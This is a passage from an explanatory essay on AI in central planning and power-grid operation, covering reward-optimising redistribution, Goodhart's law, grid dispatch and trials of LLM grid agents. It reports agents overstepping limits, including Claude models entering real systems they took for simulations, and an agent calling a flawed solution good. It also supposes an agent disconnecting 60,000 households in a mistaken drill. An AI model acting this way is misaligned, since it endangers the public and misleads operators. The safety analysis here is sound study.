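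Koster and colleagues made a value judgement by choosing majority voting as the aim. They acknowledge that their method could let a majority override a minority, and say their results do not support "AI government". They think elected people should keep control of putting policies into practice.

Later work from an overlapping team had the AI aim for total earnings instead of votes. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), four players received money from a shared pool. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, and they kept the rest. Equal payments usually emptied the pool because players stopped returning money. Payments in proportion to what each player had returned often left one player with everything. Players earned about 150% more under the AI than under the proportional rule. The AI shared more equally when the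 pool was full, and it cut off players who returned nothing, but only for a few rounds.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule that copied this behaviour. It paid roughly in proportion to past returns until the pool was nearly full, then shared more equally. In a test with 80 groups for each, a retrained AI produced higher total earnings than the simple rule, which was the aim its designers had given it. Players still preferred the simple rule, which shared the money more equally and which they found fairer and easier to understand.

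*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) also supports rules that adapt to circumstances. Its simulations suggest protecting poorer players when local resources are scarce, whereas the 2024 AI became stricter when its pool ran low. The newer simulations use a network of many pools, so the best rule may depend on how people share resources. All of these games are much simpler than a national budget, where people also disagree about what counts as a benefit.

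### When the measure replaces the aim

Most aims are hard to measure directly, so planners use a stand-in measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

Suppose a planner wants people to have good homes and tells an AI to maximise the number of flats. With enough materials for 60,000 square metres, the builders could build 1,000 flats of 60 square metres, but 2,000 flats of 30 square metres would score twice as high. The planner could add a minimum size, but each new rule closes one gap and leaves others. The AI might then put the flats where land is cheap and nobody wants to live.

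Everyone in this example is honest and follows instructions. The number of flats was a fair guide to good housing when builders had other reasons to make flats that people liked. An optimiser looks for the plan with the highest score, and some of the highest-scoring plans produce many flats of poor quality. A more capable AI searches more plans, so it is more likely to find these.

Samothrakis gives the example of a factory that must produce 100 loaves of bread and has a strong incentive to skimp on quality. He expects planners to respond with more detailed instructions, and factories to respond with more sophisticated cheating. He would rather get information about quality from the people who use the products, and keep quality control separate from production. For example, tenants could report whether they wanted to stay in their flats. A right to contest decisions would also help expose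 failures not reflected in the score.

He also suggests that planners rely less on an exact aim. Since they cannot know what people will want later, they should guarantee basic necessities and otherwise favour goods with many uses, such as tools and processed materials. For example, a local flour mill is better than a delivery of bread because people can use flour in many ways. He borrows the idea from AI research, where a situation gives an agent more "power" if the agent could do well from there under many different goals. A planner following this advice would do less damage if it misjudged what people wanted, but people would have to spend more time turning these goods into what they want, such as baking their own bread.

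## How a power grid is run, and why it is already centrally planned

Grid operators already do much of what a national planner would have to do. They work out how much each power plant should produce, send out the instructions, and repeat this every few minutes. Someone has to coordinate the plants because electricity is still hard to store in bulk, so generators must produce it at the moment people use it.

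### From milliseconds to days

Generators on a connected grid turn in step. In North America they produce alternating current at 60 hertz (cycles per second), and this frequency shows whether supply matches demand. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a guide from the body that develops the continent's reliability standards, compares frequency to the water level in a tank. The level falls when customers draw out more than the plants put in, and rises when they draw out less.

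Suppose a short circuit cuts off a 1,000 MW power plant in Kentucky. First, a protective relay detects the fault from the current on the line and opens a circuit breaker, usually within a tenth of a second. According to the *Reliability Primer* (2024) by staff at FERC, the US energy regulator, relays often reconnect a line after a preset delay in case the fault has cleared. If it hasn't, they disconnect the line until a crew can repair it. If the first relays fail, back-up relays act slightly later and cut off a larger part of the grid.

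The rest of the grid is now 1,000 MW short, and the frequency dips from Miami to Toronto. The momentum of the turbines slows the fall, giving other controls time to act. Within a fraction of a second, a device called a governor at each plant detects the lower speed and feeds the turbine more steam or water. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) classes this as primary control, which relies only on local equipment. If the frequency fell much further, relays would cut off blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

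Governors stop the fall in frequency but don't bring it back to 60 hertz. Automatic generation control, a program in the control centre of each balancing area, does that over several minutes. The United States has about a hundred of these areas. Kentucky belongs to the eastern grid, which is electrically separate from the Texas and western grids except for a few small links. Plants across the eastern areas have just raised their output, so each area's program has to calculate whether its own plants should do more.

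It does this by comparing the area's exports with its schedule and adding a correction for the frequency. Say a neighbouring area's governors have added 100 MW, so it is exporting 100 MW more than it agreed to. At this frequency, an area of its size should contribute 100 MW, so its control error is zero. The Kentucky area's governors have also added the 50 MW they should, but its exports are still 950 MW below schedule, so its control error is 950 plus 50, the whole 1,000 MW. Each area can therefore tell from its own meters whether it has to fix the shortage, whereas the AI teams that left testing to one another had no number to show whose job it was.

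British Columbia's version of the rules, WECC's *Standard BAL-005-0b*, requires each area to calculate this error at least every six seconds. If the program fails, operators must adjust the plants by hand.

Meanwhile the dispatch program calculates the cheapest way to replace the lost plant. As FERC explains, grid operators update their dispatch every few minutes, starting from a schedule set by an auction the day before. They need the earlier auction because a steam plant may take several hours to start, while a gas turbine can start within minutes.

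### Separate safety systems

Industrial plants also keep their emergency protection separate from their everyday controls. In a chemical reactor, a controller adjusts the coolant all day to hold the temperature at its target. A safety shutdown system, with its own sensor, computer and valve, cuts off the reactor's feed only if the temperature passes a fixed limit.

Suppose the controller fails dangerously once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails one time in a hundred when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both will fail at once about once in a thousand years. Suppose the company then saves money by connecting both to the same temperature sensor, whose faults cause a tenth of the controller's failures. Those failures, which engineers call common-cause failures, would also disable the shutdown system, so an accident would happen about once in ninety years.

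Keeping the shutdown system separate from the everyday controls also lets engineers treat the two differently. They may retune a controller often and connect it to the company's network, but they keep the shutdown logic short enough to test thoroughly and let very few people change it. This separation would matter just as much if an AI agent ran the everyday controls.

Relays give a grid some of the same protection. If a dispatch program sends too much power down a line, the line's relay can still disconnect it. But stopping a reactor's feed usually makes the reactor safer, whereas disconnecting a line pushes its power onto other lines. Relays protect equipment, so operators need another way to protect the supply.

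### The state estimate and the N-1 rule

An operator first has to know the grid's present condition. Some meters break, others give slightly conflicting readings, and many points have no meter. A program therefore calculates a state estimate, the set of voltages and power flows that best fits the readings and obeys the laws of physics.

At a substation with one line coming in and two going out, the power going in must equal the power going out. If the meters read 100 MW in, and 61 and 42 MW out, at least one reading is wrong. If the meters are equally reliable, the best fit is 101 MW in, and 60 and 41 MW out. If the meter that read 61 MW had read 16 MW instead, the totals would differ by 42 MW and the program would flag a probable broken meter, though it would need readings from nearby to identify which one. An economic planner has much weaker checks of this kind, because a mill and a car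 factory can agree on a false figure for the steel that passes between them.

The operator then uses the estimate in a program that simulates the loss of each major line and plant in turn. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must survive the loss of any one of them without overloading the rest. After a real failure, operators have at most 30 minutes to get the grid ready for the next one. FERC notes that they often prepare for two or more losses at once, for example where a single lightning strike could disable two lines on the same towers.

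An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and it may touch a tree. The line's relay then disconnects it, and the next line has to carry more power. The rule is meant to prevent this sequence.

### Dispatching one town for an hour

Town B needs 400 MW. Remote plants can supply it at $20 per megawatt-hour over two lines that can each carry 300 MW. Local plants charge $50.

The cheapest plan is to import all 400 MW, with 200 MW on each line. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry all 400 MW, which is 100 MW more than its limit. To obey the N-1 rule, the operator can import only 300 MW, the most one line can carry alone.

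| | Ignoring the N-1 rule | Obeying it |
|---|---|---|
| Imported power | 400 MW | 300 MW |
| Local power | None | 100 MW |
| Cost per hour | $8,000 | $11,000 |

Keeping the grid secure costs $3,000 an hour and creates two prices. Supplying one more megawatt near the remote plants would cost $20 an hour, but in town B it would cost $50 because the power would have to come from a local plant. The $30 difference is the shadow price of the import limit, because raising the limit by 1 MW would save $30 an hour. FERC divides each local price into the cost of the energy, the power lost on the way and the congestion on the lines. In town B, those parts are $20, $0 and $30.

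If every customer in town pays the local price, they pay $20,000 in total and the plants receive $11,000. The remaining $9,000 usually goes to whoever holds financial rights to the congested lines.

Engineers and regulators judged in advance whether security was worth the money, and the program applies their rule as a fixed limit. If every hour of the year were the same, the rule would cost about $26 million. Suppose that without it, each line failure would black out the town for five hours, and that every megawatt-hour not supplied costs customers $10,000. One blackout would cost $20 million, so the rule would pay for itself only if lines failed more than about 1.3 times a year. It would be worth more if a blackout could spread to other towns, and preventing that spread is the main reason for having it.

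The example simplifies by assuming identical lines, no lost power, constant demand, honest bids and local plants that can run at any level. Real grids have many connected loops, and an operator can't choose which path the power takes. Many lines can also carry more than their normal limit for a few hours. If each line in the example could briefly carry 350 MW, and local plants could take over quickly after a failure, the operator could import 350 MW and the cost would fall to $9,500.

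### When prices do not match the plan

The dispatch program produces prices as well as instructions. Hogan (2025) credits a 1988 book by Schweppe and colleagues, *Spot Pricing of Electricity*, with the idea of using prices to direct the dispatch. A local plant whose power costs $50 to produce has no reason to refuse the operator's instruction when the price is $50.

This can break down when plants have minimum output levels. Suppose the local plant must produce at least 150 MW if it runs at all. The operator still needs it, but now imports only 250 MW, and the total cost rises to $12,500. The import limit no longer binds, so one more megawatt in town B would come from a remote plant, and the local price falls to $20. The local plant would earn $3,000 for power that cost $7,500 to produce. Its owner would rather switch it off, so the operator has to cover the $4,500 loss with a separate payment.

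Philpott, Ferris and Mays (2025), in *Electricity Dispatch and Pricing using Agent Decision Rules*, explain that prices from electricity dispatch programs match those of a competitive market when costs have no sudden jumps and everyone can foresee the future. Most programs plan around a single forecast, so as wind and solar power make supply less predictable, they can misjudge how much energy to keep in a battery for later.

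### A planning board with private owners

On Streetwise Professor, Pirrong likens these auctions to Lange's planning board. He also compares them to an auctioneer imagined by the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. The auctioneer calls out prices until supply matches demand in every market. But a grid operator can't find prices by trial and error, as Lange's board would have, because a shortage of electricity could black out a region in seconds. The operator instead collects bids first and computes the prices from them.

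Unlike the state in Lange's model, the operator also doesn't own the plants. Their owners keep the savings when they cut costs and bear the loss when they bid badly. There is no single national dispatcher either, since several regional operators run these auctions and other areas have no such auctions.

Lynne Kiesling's *The promise and perils of exclusion* (2026) gives a physical reason for central dispatch. Power flows along every available path, so a buyer and a seller can't choose by contract which lines their electricity uses, and each trade changes how much power others can send. American utilities began pooling their plants in 1927, long before today's auctions, to share reserves and run the cheapest plants first.

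On the free-market energy blog MasterResource, Robert Bradley accuses Kiesling of inconsistency for criticising central planning while defending auctions that, he argues, suffer from the same knowledge problem. Michael Giberson replies there that the operator solves one particular coordination problem imperfectly, but far better than it was solved before. He cites research showing that trade became more efficient as soon as PJM, a large regional operator, took in another company's lines. Giberson has the better case. Bradley wants a real free market instead but does not explain how rival traders would share the lines without a common dispatcher.

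Kiesling says that the auction encourages truthful bids, which is plausible when many plants compete. In town B, though, the local plants must supply 100 MW whatever they charge. A company that owned all of them could bid $500 instead of $50, and the program would raise the local price to $500. As Kiesling notes, California's electricity crisis of 2000–2001 showed how badly a market can work when it is poorly designed and companies abuse their power over prices. Operators now commonly limit the bids of plants that face little competition, so somebody has to estimate those plants' true costs and, like a central planner, deal with dishonest reports.

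Even so, central dispatch works well enough for hundreds of millions of people to rely on it. Several conditions make this possible:

- A megawatt-hour is the same whoever produces it, so the program doesn't have to compare thousands of varieties at each place and time.
- Meters show within seconds what most large plants are doing.
- Engineers know the equations for how power flows, and those equations do not change.
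- Owners put their own money behind their bids.
- The program has a narrow aim, which is to meet demand at the lowest cost without breaking any limit. People decide separately whom to cut off in a shortage.

### When orders work better than prices

Operators could in theory announce a price and let each plant decide how much to produce. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a planner should do this and when it should order a quantity. The two methods would give the same result if the planner knew every cost, but the choice matters because the planner has to guess the costs.

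Suppose a planner wants about 100 crates of ball bearings. It expects the hundredth crate to cost the factory $20 to make, but the true figure could be $10 higher or lower. Each further crate costs $1 more than the last. If the planner offers $20 a crate, the factory will make 90 crates if its costs turn out $10 higher than expected, and 110 if they turn out $10 lower. If the planner orders 100 crates instead, the factory will make 100 in either case.

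The better method depends on how quickly extra crates lose their value. If assembly lines need almost exactly 100 crates, each extra crate might be worth $4 less than the one before. If customers can easily use something else, it might be worth only 25 cents less.

| If costs turn out $10 higher | Value falls by $4 a crate | Value falls by $0.25 a crate |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal output | 98 crates | 92 crates |
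| Loss from setting a price (90 crates) | $160 | $2.50 |
| Loss from ordering 100 crates | $10 | $40 |

The losses are the same size if costs turn out $10 lower. An order is therefore better by $150 when the assembly lines need a precise number, and a price is better by $37.50 when they do not. Weitzman's formula gives the same answers:

advantage of a price = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here c is how fast the cost of one more crate rises, b is how fast its value falls, and σ² is the average squared error in the planner's cost estimate, which is 100. Orders are the better method whenever b is larger than c. Greater uncertainty about costs increases the loss from choosing the wrong method but doesn't change which method is better.

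On a grid, b is very large over a few seconds, because too little power means cutting customers off and extra power has almost no use. Costs also favour orders, because for many plants the cost of each extra unit of power is nearly constant over much of their range. In town B, a price of $19 would bring no remote power, while $21 would bring as much as the plants could make. The operator therefore sends each plant an instruction in megawatts and uses the price mainly to pay for the power.

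Weitzman thought this argument applied to much of industry in the short run. A shortage of specialised ball bearings can leave workers and machines idle all along the production line, as much at General Motors as in the Soviet Union. He also noted that companies rarely use prices to allocate resources internally, and that Ford and General Motors had tried it and given it up.

Food crops are different, he argued, because they go more or less directly to consumers. Prices also work better over longer periods, as people find substitutes, and when many independent producers make the same thing. A single price then leads low-cost producers to make more and high-cost ones to make less, without the planner having to know which is which.

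Faster computers would make the choice less important. If a planner could revise its instructions constantly and factories responded at once, either method could correct its mistakes. But a steam plant would still need hours to start, however quickly an AI revised the plan.

The rule applies once the planner has decided what to produce and has a fair estimate of the costs and benefits, so it does not show that a planner could run an economy by giving orders. Weitzman points out that choosing the right quantity takes exactly the same information as choosing the right price.

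### From a grid to an economy

Grid dispatch is good evidence that one computer program can coordinate hundreds of power plants, minute by minute, within strict physical limits. This weakens any claim that central planning can never work. But the program gets much of its information from the markets around it.

The owner of a remote plant knows its power costs $20 because the plant buys fuel, hires staff and borrows money at market prices. Kiesling argued in her Knowledge Problem blog post that a computer can process such figures, but that people must first judge what things are worth in other uses. If one planner also ran the gas fields, railways and turbine factories, it would have to work out those values itself, and the success of dispatch doesn't show that it could.

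Dispatch also takes the existing plants and lines as given. Deciding what to build is much harder, even on a grid. *Governing the Grid* (Flood, 2026) cites projections that peak demand in the United States will grow by between 103 and 197 GW by 2030, depending mostly on how many data centres companies build. Planners can't measure future demand, and Americans still disagree about who should plan and pay for the new equipment. According to Kiesling, projects with a combined capacity of 2,600 GW were waiting to connect by 2024, more than twice the capacity of all existing American power plants combined, though many of the projects were speculative. She blames part of the delay on rules that operators designed for large fossil-fuel plants. A dissatisfied developer cannot simply move to a rival grid.

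Some regions run capacity markets, which pay companies now for being able to produce power up to three years later. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Time to Double Down on Uniform Pricing in U.S. Energy Markets* defends the short-term auctions but criticises capacity markets for relying on assumptions, speculation and the politics of the companies involved. *Reliable power grid* (Ballouz, Mathias and colleagues, 2021) argues that a central body should instead sign long-term contracts for reliability, and that these contracts cannot be based on real-time prices. This would mean more planning, but it would still depend on forecasts.

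A national planner would face decisions like these in every industry, from steelworks to hospitals. Most of its important choices would be more like deciding whether to build a power station than deciding when to dispatch one.

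## General AI as a grid operator: trials, wrong actions and safety checks

A dispatch program can automatically replace the output of a lost power plant, but people still handle much of what follows a fault. Operators read the alarms, work out what has failed, decide which switches to open or close, and phone neighbouring control rooms. This work takes reading and judgement as well as calculation, so researchers have started to test whether an AI agent built on a language model could do it. All the trials below use simulated grids.

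### From alarm to action

Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, describe a run in which an agent deals with the loss of a line. Its steps are typical of such systems:

1. The agent learns which line has failed, saves a copy of the network so that it can undo its changes, and marks the line as disconnected.
2. It calls a power-flow solver, a program that calculates the voltage at every point and the power on every line. The solver finds two points where the voltage is 7% and 9% above normal, although the limit is 5%.
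3. The agent proposes lower voltage settings for two generators.
4. It tries these settings on the simulated network and runs the solver again, which finds nothing outside its limits.
5. It reports the repair. In a control room, it would submit the change to an operator for approval or, with more delegation, send it straight to the equipment.

The repair worked, but the agent was probably wrong to attribute the high voltages to the lost line. Elsewhere in the same tutorial, an undamaged test network with 14 buses (points where lines, plants or customers connect) has exactly the same voltages at the same two points, so the problem seems to have existed before the line failed. An operator who trusted the agent's explanation would learn something false about the grid, even though every number in it came from the solver.

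Agents need the solver because language models are poor at this arithmetic. When Rojas and colleagues gave three models a 118-bus network and no solver, the models' estimates of the power on each line were wrong by 54 to 99 MW on average. Errors that large could hide an overload or make a safe line appear overloaded. With the solver, the average error was below 0.01 MW.

### Trials on small networks

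*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among five agents. One plans a repair, another carries it out on a simulated copy of the grid, and a third checks the result and restores the earlier state if the repair has not helped. The planner is instructed to try switches first, then batteries, and to cut customers' demand only as a last resort.

The researchers tested six language models as the planner on networks of 14 to 69 buses, with up to 29 violations at once. A violation is a voltage or flow outside its limits, or a point cut off from the grid. Four models fixed every scenario, and two small ones fixed 63% and 44%. The fastest model averaged less than six seconds, which is far too slow to replace a protective relay but quick for an operator who has up to 30 minutes to prepare the grid for its next failure.

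Some of this success may have come from allowing the agent to place new batteries anywhere, up to a fixed number, which most models did often. A real operator responding to a fault can use only the batteries already on the grid. Zhang and colleagues also left a comparison with conventional optimisers for later work, so it is unclear whether the agents' repairs were better or worse than those an optimiser would find.

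*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) tested agents on dispatch and on finding dangerous line failures. All six models solved the dispatch problem for a 118-bus network every time, but a sample run in the paper gives reason for caution about what counted as solved. Customers used 4,242 MW while the plants produced only 3,868 MW, which cannot balance unless something is missing from the totals. The agent pointed out the gap and suggested checking the data, but still described the quality of the solution as good. The busiest line in that run carried about 4% of its limit, so the agent faced nothing like the congestion that makes power expensive in town B.

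For line failures, the models had to name the five lines whose loss would do the most harm. Five models gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137% of a line's limit. GPT-5 Mini listed one different line and reported a worst overload of 165%. The researchers had no reference answer to show whether GPT-5 Mini made a mistake or the other five missed the most dangerous failure. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* page describes the system as a co-pilot that gives operators recommendations and does not replace them. On this evidence, that seems the right role for it.

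In the hardest repair test, from the July 2026 tutorial, Rojas and colleagues gave an agent 13 scenarios on each of three networks. The scenarios included line outages, equipment failures and mismatches between supply and demand. A repair counted only if the solver found no violations afterwards, regardless of what the agent reported.

| Network | Scenarios fully repaired | Violations before | Violations after |
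|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 8 of 13 | 48 | 8 |
| 30 buses | 6 of 13 | 128 | 67 |
| 57 buses | 3 of 13 | 321 | 162 |

The agent repaired 17 of the 39 scenarios and removed about half of all violations. The same model repaired only three when it had to propose a single change without a solver. But removing half the violations may not be enough on a real grid, because one line that stays overloaded can sag into a tree.

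The agent also needed more tool calls on larger networks, averaging 13 on the smallest and 42.5 on the largest, where it often ran out of its allowed 50 rounds. It used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model would probably do much better, but it's less clear how much of that improvement would carry over to a network hundreds of times larger.

### How far these networks are from a real grid

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles, 2026) says that a mid-sized utility has about 1,000 buses and a large transmission operator about 10,000. The largest network in the repair test was less than 1% of the size of a large operator's grid. The paper also notes that the standard networks used to test GridMind have practically unlimited transmission capacity, which removes much of the difficulty of the tests.

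Tsybina and colleagues built a typical agent and gave it planning questions at six levels of difficulty, on networks with realistic limits. On networks of 100 and 1,000 buses, it could answer only the two easiest levels, which included the question of where a new 100 MW customer could connect. The third level required simulating single failures near a new customer, the basic calculation behind the N-1 rule. The version using an OpenAI model tried to work out what counted as a failure but never ran a simulation.

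Some of these failures came mainly from the software around the language model. With 10,000 buses, it copied the entire network for every test and produced a description too long for the model to read. The team has since fixed both problems at that size. In *AgentiGrid* (2026), a later version of the same agent matched a simulation designed by people in all 120 sessions with four language models. The task was fairly simple, but the result suggests that better tools can remove some of the limits quickly.

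A larger network has more possible failures, so an agent may also have to choose which ones to test. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the 20 worst double failures on a 39-bus network. Its 46 lines make 1,035 possible pairs, and each agent could test only 80 of them. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the worst 20 on average, while a simple rule of testing pairs of heavily loaded lines found 52%. None of the four language models tried to reduce the danger by changing the plants' output, although they had a tool to do so.

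A computer could easily test all 1,035 pairs. But a grid with 10,000 lines has about 50 million, so a real operator needs a good way to choose which to test. The result suggests giving the agent the simple rule as a tool and telling it when to use it.

Agents have done better on more routine work. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) tested an assistant on a detailed simulation of the Greek transmission grid. The assistant's main model completed 93.7% of its tasks, which covered data analysis and simulation, and separate software supplied every number in the answers. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) required agents to combine sensor readings with documents about power equipment, and the best model answered 74.2% of questions correctly. An assistant with either score would be useful if an engineer reviewed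 its work. Both scores are low for a system that acts alone, since even at 93.7% about one task in sixteen fails.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, which the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to run harder tests of language models and agents. The testbed is meant to measure what they can do in power systems and industrial control, where they are reliable, and how far they could help an attacker.

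With Stormbreaker, testers can change one part of the set-up, such as the instructions, the tools or the simulated grid, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the agent fails. For example, they could simulate the same line fault on grids of 57, 500 and 5,000 buses, or remove one more sensor each time. Such a test would be more useful to a utility than a single average score, because it would show which conditions the agent cannot handle. The July announcement contains no results.

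There is little evidence on how agents compare with human operators. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared control-room operators who had AI decision support with others who had only prioritised alarms and digital procedures. The group with AI performed better overall in two of the three scenarios, which supports using AI as an adviser. None of the grid trials above gave the same faults to both an agent and a qualified operator, so they cannot show whether replacing the operator would make a grid safer.

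### Actions the grid cannot safely take

An agent's action can be wrong because it would break a physical limit, because it was chosen for a grid that differs from the real one, or because the agent misunderstands its situation. Physical limits are the easiest to check.

*FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) studies how agents restore power after other equipment has isolated a fault. The agent reconnects healthy sections by closing switches to neighbouring circuits, but it can overload those circuits if it moves too much demand onto them. The study tested five small open models on 800 simulated cases. At least half of each model's runs matched the best known plan, but the worst 5% of runs had results as bad, or nearly as bad, as doing nothing.

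The models also proposed about one unsafe action for every five or six runs. Separate software blocked all of these before they reached the simulated grid. Over the whole study, it blocked 15,706 actions, 96.4% of which would have broken a physical limit.

That software checked each action against the true state of the simulated grid, but a real control room has to rely on a model of the grid that may contain mistakes. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) measured how much such mistakes matter. His program simulates each proposed action and releases it only if the network stays connected, no line or generator exceeds its limit, and the action cuts off no more than a set amount of demand. Otherwise it blocks the action and alerts a person.

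In 500 trials on a 14-bus network, a random program standing in for a compromised language model proposed 421 unsafe actions, and the check blocked all of them. This mainly confirms that the program follows its own rules, since the same grid model decided which actions counted as unsafe. Rafy then made the lines' real limits lower than the check assumed:

| Real line limits compared with assumed limits | Unsafe actions approved |
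|---|---|
| The same | 0% |
| 5% lower | 10% |
| 10% lower | 17% |
| 20% lower | 30% |

Errors in measured demand did less harm than optimistic line limits. With demand errors of up to 20% in either direction at each bus, the check approved about 6% of unsafe actions, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Errors in optimistic line limits can't cancel out because the limits are all too high.

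An operator could protect against this by assuming lower limits. In town B, a 20% margin would reduce the safe import from 300 MW to 240 MW. Local plants would have to produce the other 60 MW, at an extra cost of $1,800 an hour. If the original limits were accurate, the town would pay that without any benefit. Measuring the real limits more often might be cheaper, and would show when they had changed, since a line can carry less power in hot, still weather.

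The check also ignored voltage, so it would have missed the problem in the tutorial's example. It did not apply the N-1 rule either, so it would have let town B import all 400 MW. A utility would need to add both tests before relying on such a check to let an agent act.

### Right for the wrong grid

Human operators acting on incorrect information about the grid contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.–Canada Power System Outage Task Force published its findings in 2004 in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout*.

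Soon after noon, the state estimator at the Midwest's regional coordinator stopped giving reliable results because it had no information about a line outage. An analyst corrected the problem but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on. When colleagues noticed, a second missing line outage disrupted the estimator again, and the coordinator could not reliably assess the grid's condition for most of the afternoon.

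At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, also failed. Nobody in the control room knew, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m. three major lines touched trees and disconnected. Callers reported signs of trouble, but the operators gave these reports too little weight because their own screens showed no alarms.

Doing nothing was reasonable given what the operators mistakenly believed about the grid's condition. Investigators later concluded that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider blackout, which had stopped spreading by about 4:13 p.m.

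A general-purpose agent might have helped that afternoon by comparing the phone calls with the alarm log and pointing out that the log had recorded nothing for an hour. But it would have needed access to the calls and instructions to treat a gap in the log as a possible fault.

Agents perform worse when their information is poor. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary scored restoration plans on a scale where 0 matches the best known plan and 1 is no better than doing nothing. A Llama model averaged 0.065 with complete and accurate reports and 0.158 with fewer sensors and more errors. The best model's average rose only from 0.060 to 0.089. An idealised form of conventional restoration software did slightly better than any of the language models when reports were noisy.

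A simulation check gives little protection if it uses the same faulty data as the agent. In simulated tests with corrupted data, Xia (2026) found in *Agreement Is Not Assurance* that such a check approved 95% of unsafe requests, compared with 3.1% for a check that used independent meter readings.

### Mistaking a real system for a simulation

An agent with accurate data may still misjudge what its actions will do because it believes that none of them are real. Anthropic examined this problem in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers four cases where its Claude models entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests.

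The testers told the models they were working in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had given the models access to the internet. The models saw evidence that the systems were real, but gave it too little weight and carried on with their tasks. Anthropic judged this reckless and misaligned, though it found no sign in these four cases that the models had tried to hide what they did.

A grid agent could easily make a similar mistake, since its developers would train and test it on simulated grids made to resemble the real one as closely as possible. Suppose the agent thinks it is in a drill and disconnects a district of 60,000 households to see how the network responds. The disconnection might well pass a simulation check, because cutting demand usually reduces the load on the lines. A limit on how much demand the agent may cut, like the one in Rafy's program, would stop a large disconnection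 but could allow a small one.

Human operators at FirstEnergy also discounted evidence that contradicted their beliefs. But a person training on a simulator usually knows it is a drill from the room, the instructor and the timetable. An AI agent may see only text and numbers, which could be identical in a drill and a real emergency. Telling it to assume that everything is real would make it more careful, but it might then refuse to take part in useful tests.

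Engineers can keep an agent disconnected from live equipment during tests, and have someone check this before each one, which is safer than relying on what the agent believes. In Anthropic's cases that separation had failed, and the models' own judgement did not make up for it.

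## When one error reaches a whole country

Each agent in the grid trials controlled a single simulated network. A national operator might put the same model in every control room, because one model is cheaper to buy, test and update than twenty. The same mistake could then occur in every control room on the same day.

### Shared faults and spreading faults

In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share one fault, as when the reactor's controller and its shutdown system relied on the same temperature sensor. In a cascade, a failure spreads because each part that fails overloads the next.

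A failure that spreads from one part to another is a cascade, and the second part would have kept working if the first had. Failures with a common cause would happen anyway. If twenty control rooms run a program that crashes on 29 February, each will crash regardless of the others. But when a power line touches a tree and its power moves to a second line and overloads it, the second line would have kept working if the first had stayed in service.

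Cascades and shared faults also need different remedies. Cutting the links between regions can stop a cascade, but it does not fix a fault that every region already has. Giving each region different software helps with those faults, although an overload can still move along the lines.

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that small errors can spread between AI agents, much as cheating did in Vaid's experiments.

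### Twenty regions

Suppose a country has twenty regions, and each region's controller has a 1% chance of failing in any year. The average number of failures is the same whether the regions have separate controllers or share one model, but the pattern of failures is very different.

| | Separate controllers | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average regions lost per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one region fails | 18% | 1% |
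| Chance that all twenty fail together | 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 100 |

The table assumes that separate controllers fail independently and that copies of the shared model have every fault in common.

The choice between a shared model and separate controllers matters because one failure of all twenty regions does more harm than twenty separate failures. When one region loses power, the others can send it electricity, repair crews and mobile generators, but when all twenty lose power, none can help the others. A simple way to represent this is to count harm as the square of the number of regions lost, so that losing one region counts as 1 and losing all twenty counts as 400. Expected harm is then 4 a year with the shared model and 0.238 with separate controllers, about one-seventeenth as much.

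Squaring counts each failed region once and each pair of failed regions twice. With 190 possible pairs, this gives:

expected harm = 0.2 + 380 × (chance that two given regions fail together)

That chance is 1 in 10,000 for independent controllers and 1 in 100 for identical ones. Real controllers would fall somewhere between.

### How much different models have in common

Reliability engineers describe partly shared faults with the beta factor, the share of a part's failures that come from a cause affecting all the similar parts. In the reactor example it was 10% for the controller. Applied to the twenty regions, it gives these results:

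| Beta factor | Chance that all twenty fail together | Expected harm compared with independent controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10^40 | The same |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.6 times |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 9 times |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 17 times |

Even a tiny overlap between the controllers makes the figure of 1 in 10^40 wrong by dozens of orders of magnitude, so it means little in practice.

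A utility could estimate the beta factor for two AI controllers by giving both the same 1,000 simulated emergencies. If each mishandled ten, including four that both mishandled, the beta factor would be about 40%. Related studies have measured how closely language models' mistakes resemble one another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Buying the best model from each supplier may therefore provide less variety than it seems to.

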